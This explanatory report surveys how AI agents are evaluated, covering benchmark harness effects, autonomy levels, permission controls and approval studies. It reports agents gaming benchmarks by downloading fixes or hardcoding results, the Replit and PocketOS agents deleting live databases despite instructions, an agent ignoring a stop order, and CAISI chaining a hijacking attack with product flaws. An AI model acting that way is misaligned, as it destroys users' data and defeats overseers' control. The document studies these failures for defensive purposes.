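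The estimates are also imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which changed the estimates somewhat, but mostly within the earlier ranges. That set is now also too easy for strong models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The time horizon is therefore a good record of progress up to early 2026 but a poor way to compare the strongest models now.

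### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because an agent can go wrong at each step. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and every step must be right, its chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over the 50 tool calls of a typical Manus task in 2025, the chance would be 61%. To have a 50% chance of completing 100 steps, the agent would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time.

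This arithmetic assumes that one mistake ruins the job. In the O'Brien repair, though, the agent recovered from a faulty edit. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs four errors out of five. Only 0.2% of steps then contain an unrepaired error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 82%. Halving the error rate without any repairs would raise it only to 61%.

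Recovery of this kind is common. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to examine 1,634 agent transcripts from three benchmarks. On the two that involve scientific programming and reproducing published results, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Runs in which the agent repaired an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Runs in which it checked a result, for instance by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect easier tasks, where errors are easier to fix.

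Errors can also make later errors more likely, which breaks the independence assumption in the other direction. METR (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a bad four-step plan that undermined the later steps, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Failing agents often don't stop early. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many output tokens as the median successful one, so a product's failures can cost its customer more than its successes.

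### How much the harness matters

Kapoor and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons of models and harnesses together, making 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. On a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better with one called SeeAct, much as in the invented table. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 for the whole benchmark, while GPT-5 in SeeAct scored within two percentage points of it for $171. The two runs used different models as well as different harnesses, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

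Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, later analysed data on 22 benchmarks from this leaderboard and a second collection. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each benchmark ranks fixed pairs of model and harness, and how reliably it ranks the underlying models. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the pairs but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models, because some models benefit more than others from a particular harness.

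Adding tasks to a benchmark would make its model rankings only slightly more reliable. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking approaches M / (M + I/n), where M is the variance between models, I is the variance from particular pairings of model and harness, and n is the number of harnesses. If M is twice I, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with one harness, but four harnesses raise the limit to 0.89. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the actual benchmarks by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard that is a good guide for someone buying the exact combination it tested can therefore be a poor guide for a builder choosing a model for a different harness.

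#### One model's score nearly doubles

CORE-Bench Hard consists of 45 tasks in which an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and must reproduce its results. The leaderboard's team had tested every model in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then tried Claude Code, and the team confirmed his results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
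|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in one harness and the worst in the other. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and the run cost less. The leaderboard lists the Claude Code run at $87 on its *Claude Code* page and the CORE-Agent run at $169 on its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page.

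The team offered two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held back stronger ones. The figures for Opus 4.1 fit either one, and the team ran no experiment to test which is right. If the first is right, companies that make both the model and the harness have an advantage over those that build on another company's model.

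#### METR finds no difference

METR's comparison suggests the opposite. METR normally uses two simple harnesses of its own. ReAct alternates between an action and its result. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them, and executes the best one. Sceptics had suggested that commercial products would do much better, so METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

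METR resampled its results many times to judge their uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget barely changed the preliminary result for Claude Code.

METR points out that Claude Code and Codex normally have a user who checks in on the work, but its tests have none. In the tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, with no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5, although the variant that OpenAI trained for Codex might work better in that harness.

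The two results involve the same model, Opus 4.5, and the same product. They are compatible if CORE-Agent was a bad match for Opus 4.5 and ReAct was a decent one. A bad harness can greatly lower a good model's score, but an elaborate harness won't necessarily beat a simple one that works.

#### Replications in 2026

The most careful replication supports this reading, at least for coding. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, noticed that earlier studies had seldom checked how much a score changes when the same agent runs again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software faults.

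No harness was consistently the best. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the hardest tasks across all harnesses, while Qwen3.6, a much smaller model, solved 10 to 15.

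Liu and Han did find that the choice of harness made a large difference with certain models. OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The harness's effect on cost was similarly unpredictable. For some models the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

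Their reruns also help in judging other studies. With 45 tasks, a real difference of a dozen points shows up only about half the time. The nine-point drop for Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench could therefore be chance, but the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be chance.

Two other studies also found that models get similar scores in different good harnesses. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested models on 53 tasks involving the software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 69.8% for Opus 5 in Claude Code. This counts against the idea that a model always does best in its own developer's harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on long AI research tasks. The best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. The average of the three differed somewhat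 more, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Other results show larger effects. In *OS-Bench* (2026), where agents adapt programs to another operating system, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at 21 of about 91 tasks with one harness and 10 with another. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on three models and found substantial differences, with the Hermes Agent harness performing best on all three.

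The biggest effects come from outside coding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points depending on the harness. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The weakest harness for Opus on those questions also had a different web tool, so the design of the loop may explain only part of the gap. Still, the results went against Starace's preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness.

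On the evidence so far, a buyer choosing between well-made coding harnesses should probably compare costs first. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. There are too few careful comparisons of harnesses for general assistance to assume that the choice makes no difference.

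Harnesses with similar scores may still fail in different ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical failure, whichever model it ran. For example, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands tended to fail at verification or reach its turn limit. A user waiting for the result would notice the difference even if the success rates were equal.

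### Research

The most detailed figures on research come from OpenAI, which tracks how its own staff use agents. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers tasks that researchers delegated in their ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

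These percentages aren't time horizons, because nobody chose the tasks to be representative. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate the effect of better models, because researchers may have learned which jobs to hand over. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

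The condition "with nobody stepping in" matters a great deal. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. A product that completes most long tasks with occasional help may complete only a minority of them alone.

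Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. By its count, that share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI notes that the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

### Coding

The best agents score close to the maximum on tests of fixing isolated software faults. Liu and Han report that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 422 of 447 tasks (94%) from the easier part of SWE-bench Verified and about 80% of the hardest 45. For comparison, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 34% to 54%, depending on the harness, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

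Agents score much lower when tasks more closely resemble a real job. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that Xinping Lei and colleagues published in November 2026, puts agents into a simulated software company. In each of its 101 assignments, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments in full. An assignment counts as complete only if every part is right, so some of the gap comes from errors compounding across parts. The agents also had to find out what their colleagues wanted, whereas ordinary coding benchmarks state the requirements.

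A benchmark in which code quality can deteriorate over successive stages shows a similar gap. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, the top entries solve about 66% to 74% of stages by the core tests but only 14% to 16% by the strictest standard. At its "extra high" effort setting, GPT-6 Astra met the strictest standard on 32 of 196 stages, at $3.87 per stage. At medium effort, in a slightly newer version of Codex, it met that standard on 29, at $1.33 per stage, about a third of the price.

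Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted coding agents to estimate the agents' effects. Agents raised coding productivity, but total software output rose by less because human review of the code became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

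### Office work

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on professional tasks in three fields. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 41% of single attempts in corporate law, 46% in management consulting and 48% in investment banking. It led in law and came second in the other two fields. Newer models may well do better.

All models on that benchmark ran in a ReAct harness, so the figures measure models in a plain loop, not the office products that companies sell. Cost again changes the comparison, because the models use different numbers of tokens. Mercor reports that Fable 5 averaged about 924,000 tokens per task, 70% fewer than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

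Narrower office tasks are much easier. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet edits with clear instructions, and it succeeded on 87% to 89% of them in all three harnesses. On hard questions about business data, it scored between 71% and 76%. A company can expect far better results from an agent that reformats spreadsheets than from one that drafts legal advice, even if the spreadsheet agent uses a cheaper model.

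### Faults in the benchmarks

All of these scores depend on tests that can be wrong. Most obviously, an agent can find the answer instead of working it out. When Liu and Han first ran their coding tasks with internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the network, but a model may still have learned the fixes in training, because they have been public for years. The 94% for Opus 5.5 may therefore overstate how well it would handle a fault nobody has fixed yet.

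Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which an agent found a benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In a customer-service benchmark, the harness contained some of the test examples. The researchers discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, when they analyzed the logs. The accuracy figures alone did not reveal it.

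Benchmark faults can also lower scores. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, and the last 17 points came from corrected grading. The automatic grader had rejected answers with tiny rounding differences and valid readings of unclear questions. The team marked the agent's answers to eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth that was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Hardly anyone had noticed these errors while the best agents scored around 20%. When an agent gets close to a perfect score, its remaining failures may be due more to the benchmark than to the agent.

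Some faults affect one harness more than another and can be mistaken for a difference in quality. METR's scoring program at first rejected some correct answers from the commercial harnesses because of extra spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses used a different copy of a program than the grader did and lost 13 attempts as a result. Liu and Han cite Zheng and colleagues, who raised one harness's score from 19% to 73% by connecting it to the benchmark properly.

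Even a correct score does not show how an agent fails. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks score both an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details as zero. They also found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. Two products with equal success rates can therefore differ greatly in how much harm their failures cause.

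## How much an agent may do without asking

The harm a failing agent does depends partly on what it can access and whether anyone steps in. People often use "autonomy" to mean a mix of ability, permissions and supervision. An agent's ability is what it can get done when nothing blocks it. Its permissions are the files, accounts and services that its tools and passwords let it use. Supervision is how closely a person follows the work and whether they intervene.

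Suppose the agent that repaired the O'Brien orders can edit the shop's code, cannot open the live customer database, and needs the owner's approval for each command. With a stronger model it could fix harder faults, but its access and the need for approval would stay the same. If the owner saved the database password in a file the agent can read, the agent could delete every customer record, although the owner would still have to approve the command. If the owner turned off the approval prompts instead, the agent's skill and access would not change, but nobody would check its commands.

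Permissions in this sense are technical: telling the agent to leave the database alone does not disable the password.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the five autonomy levels, which measure only supervision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a builder designs an agent to work without its user, and treats this as a choice the builder can make separately from the model and the tools. Its example keeps the agent and the request fixed, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and varies the user's role.

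| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Directs every step |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the plan and work in parallel | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the work or requests changes |
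| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects when asked |
| L5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, and traces the levels to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely.

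An agent with a high level of autonomy is not necessarily high-risk. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. An L4 agent may also be about as dangerous as an L5 agent if the only difference is that a user must click to approve its actions and does so carelessly.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on test tasks with no help, then adds more user involvement each round until the agent succeeds often enough. This makes ability part of the measurement again, because an agent that works entirely alone but usually fails would receive a low level.

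### Levels in real products

Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. At L2 it shares the work with the user, and at L4 it runs alone until a sensitive step, such as a checkout, needs approval. The levels, like the four tests for agents, therefore apply better to a particular session or setting than to a whole product.

HubSpot's Breeze Agents operate at a higher level of autonomy after deployment than during design. While an employee fills in the template and chooses the triggers, the process is at L1 to L3. After deployment, a change in a customer record can start the agent, which then runs at L5. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval, so the employee who set one up may never see an individual run.

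In the AI Agent Index, chat assistants mostly stay at autonomy levels L1 to L3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents operate at L4 to L5, and two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user little chance to intervene before a task ends. Enterprise agents often rise to L3 to L5 once deployed, when a new email or a database change can trigger them.

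Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. Four products run autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers didn't test the products, so some may have a stop option that isn't documented. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Even Feng and colleagues' definition of an L5 agent includes an off-switch, so an agent with no stop control would not meet it.

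### Controls and the failures they prevent

With an approval prompt, the harness waits for the user's answer before carrying out an action. This prevents mistakes that the user would recognise, such as an email addressed to the wrong client.

An allowlist names the actions that may run without a prompt, and the harness blocks everything else or asks about it. This protects against actions that nobody anticipated and spares the user questions about harmless ones. However, an allowlist usually matches the text of a command rather than its effect. A rule against the delete command `rm` does not stop a Python program that deletes the same file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that a command filter had failed this way in 52 of them. Users also write rules that are far too broad. According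 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), half of active command-line users had added their own rules by June, and many of these rules let any Python program run, which allows almost anything.

Scoped credentials are passwords or access tokens that work only for certain data or actions, which limits what an agent's mistakes can affect. An agent with a token only for the test version of a website can't damage the live one, even if it gets the task wrong.

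A spending limit caps how much a user can lose when an agent makes a wrong purchase or gets stuck in a loop that keeps calling an expensive model. The limit has to cover total spending as well as each payment, since many small purchases could otherwise add up to a large sum. An agent can still make a bad purchase within the limit, so products such as Muse also ask the user before they buy.

Making an agent's actions reversible keeps its mistakes from becoming permanent. Among the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also records what each command changed, so that the agent can undo its own errors. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in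 the other three still awaited the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. Undoing changes cannot take back a leaked password, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and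 intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls from other companies' agents that run on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. This is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

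By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with prompts switched off. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers might be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

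People did better in a study of everyday tasks, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

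| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what the assistant could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach. Nearly everyone, for instance, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The rules did significantly worse than approving every action, but the difference from model review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

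The refusal rates of 13.6% and 59.6% are not directly comparable, and differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount or recipient, and questionable actions were common. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous technical command among many routine ones, which is closer to how a coding agent is used.

### Does human approval make an agent safe?

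The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. The person sees every consequential action before it runs.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The person has time to judge it.
4. The person can refuse, and the refusal holds.

If all four are true, a harmful action can run only if someone knowingly accepts it.

Many actions never produce a prompt, so users may not see them before they happen. In 80 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, users had turned on automatic approval. The harness could always ask about certain kinds of action, such as payments and deletions, but this works only if every route to the action passes through the same check. In 77 of the cases, the harness's rules covered its own file tools but not the command line, so an agent that could not delete a file with the tool could delete it with a command.

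It is harder to ensure that users understand what they are approving, because prompts for coding agents usually show a command and not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, sending a file to a colleague may be harmless unless the agent has just copied salary data into it. Builders can describe effects in plain language, as Yan did, yet the participants who checked every action still approved 40% of the overreach. Asking people to approve plans may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. Some of those plan rejections presumably concern taste more than danger, and the agent's later commands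 may not follow the approved plan.

Reviewers run short of time when an agent asks for approval constantly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred and has begun to click "approve" by habit. It proposes treating reviewers' attention as limited and having the agent ask only when it matters.

Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on most non-enterprise plans since August 2026, applies this idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them within the project need no check. A second model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to allow a bad command. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. In a test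 on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17%. It often identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for drastic action. Anthropic calls auto mode a big improvement on having no prompts but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The five levels barely reflect this difference because they measure only the user's involvement, not automatic checks.

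Users can reliably refuse an agent's actions only if they have a control that works regardless of what the model outputs. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A working stop button solves this problem for long jobs, but not when the first action does all the damage.

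Asking for approval makes sense when an agent is about to buy a train ticket, because it can show the user the route, date and price, and the purchase can wait. The case for asking is much weaker when a coding agent issues hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Narrow permissions and a way to undo mistakes protect the user there even if nobody is paying attention.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then output a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

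The agent had been told not to act without approval, but its system permissions allowed it to. According to SaaStr's own account, it had direct access to the live database during development. The freeze consisted of written instructions, eleven of them in capital letters, and Replit's system had no way to enforce them. The agent later produced text attributing the deletion to panic over empty query results, but this is weak evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake.

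Lemkin had no chance to approve or refuse the command because he did not see it before it ran. An approval prompt might have saved the data, but only if he had understood it. SaaStr's team had not realised that the preview and live versions of the application shared one database, so a request to clear it could have looked harmless. The request would also have come during more than 100 hours of work with the agent.

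If the agent had only had credentials for a separate development database, the same command would have deleted only test data, whether or not anyone was paying attention. Replit introduced this separation within days, along with better recovery and a mode for planning without making changes. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, and *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include connected databases. SaaStr noted that the planning mode still would not enforce a true freeze.

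Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a similar accident in April 2026. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it looked for access, found a token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion. The token covered the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment.

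A token with narrower permissions could have kept the agent away from the live data. A delay before deletion could also have protected it. Railway already gave people who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but it carried out deletions requested by programs immediately. This one took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance to intervene. Railway restored the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

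## What is being tested when an agent is assessed

Evaluators can assess the model, the agent product or the agent in one deployment, and a good result for one may mean little for the other two. For example, testing Claude Opus 4.6 by itself could not have shown that a token on a PocketOS computer gave access to the company's live database, because the token belonged to one customer's set-up.

### Model, product and deployment

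| Object | Who can test it | Access they need | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, and outside evaluators | The ability to send prompts; for deeper tests, the model's raw reasoning and versions without some of its safeguards | Faulty tools, excessive permissions, weak sandboxes |
| Agent product | The builder, and anyone with an account | Realistic copies of the websites and files the agent will use; ideally also the harness code and logs | Dangerous abilities that the product's filters hide; customers' own settings |
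| Deployment | The deployer, or a tester it hires | The actual permissions, passwords and rules, with a copy of the data | Rare faults in the model; other customers' set-ups |

Outsiders can do some model testing without the developer's involvement, as METR did when it assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. However, METR has done most of its assessments in partnership with the developer.

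An agent product has parts that a test of the model alone does not cover. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each Dot and a separate check before the Dot acts. Evaluators have to test Dots itself, as well as the model behind it, to find out whether that check works.

The same product can also be fairly safe for one customer and dangerous for another. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) collected reports of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and, in one case, a production database. OpenAI already knew of the problem, having listed unauthorised destructive actions as a form of misalignment in the model's system card. Every incident Vaughan found happened in full-access mode with no sandbox, so whether users lost files seems to have depended on a setting. These public complaints don't give a failure rate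 for either mode, though, because nobody knows how many people used each.

### What companies publish about safety

Few companies publish tests of their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, including guardrails, sandboxing, internal test results and third-party testing, on each of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. They found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Information was missing most often for enterprise platforms (66% of entries), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

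Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 products and count it as documented for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of the remaining four, since HubSpot mentions a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) by the firm PacketLabs but gives no methods or results.

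Only four products have a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is uncertain because a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent for four of those 13.

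The amount of public information varied widely between products, from all eight categories for Claude Code to one for Manus. Nine products came with capability benchmarks, often without any matching safety results. Developers of enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. A certificate such as SOC 2 helps a buyer judge how a company protects data, but it doesn't show whether an agent will delete the wrong records.

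The Index covers only public information, so a company that tests thoroughly in private would look the same as one that doesn't test at all. It also covers only information about the agent, so a product can have empty entries even if its model has been tested extensively. The data stop at the end of 2025.

### What a system card for an agent adds

OpenAI's cards for its Codex models combine model tests with material about the product. The 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes conversational safety tests, even though OpenAI does not intend the model for conversation. The model performed about as well on them as GPT-5.2-Thinking. A separate part of the card covers the sandbox. In the cloud, Codex runs in an isolated container, away from the user's computer, with network access off by default. When it runs locally, the type of sandbox depends on the interface. The card therefore covers agents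 with different protections, and a customer needs to know which protections apply.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on the models' training and on their biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. No result in those sections could show whether a Codex container is secure, because the container isn't part of the model.

An earlier Codex card, for the model codex-1, lists four risks specific to the product. A user might request something harmful, such as malicious software. A prompt injection might lead the agent to leak data. The agent might make a coding mistake, or falsely report that it had finished a task. OpenAI restricted network access as one safeguard against both harmful requests and coding mistakes. A test for weapons knowledge would hardly cover false reports of finished work, though these matter to anyone who relies on the agent.

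The product can also change what counts as a good score. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI judged the result acceptable because it did not expect anyone to use the model in conversational products. That reasoning is sound for Codex, but it would not apply if another company put the model into a chat assistant. Other companies, such as Warp, have offered Codex models in their own products.

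Readers of system cards should distinguish descriptions of safeguards from test results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes extra controls for new risks that came with terminal access and a wider group of users. These descriptions show customers what OpenAI intended, but someone has to attack the controls to learn whether they work.

### How government institutes test agents

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand its architecture, and the team later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user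 on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI at first thought attackers could not use the flaws because other protections in the product blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, which got past the AI-based protections. The full chain worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

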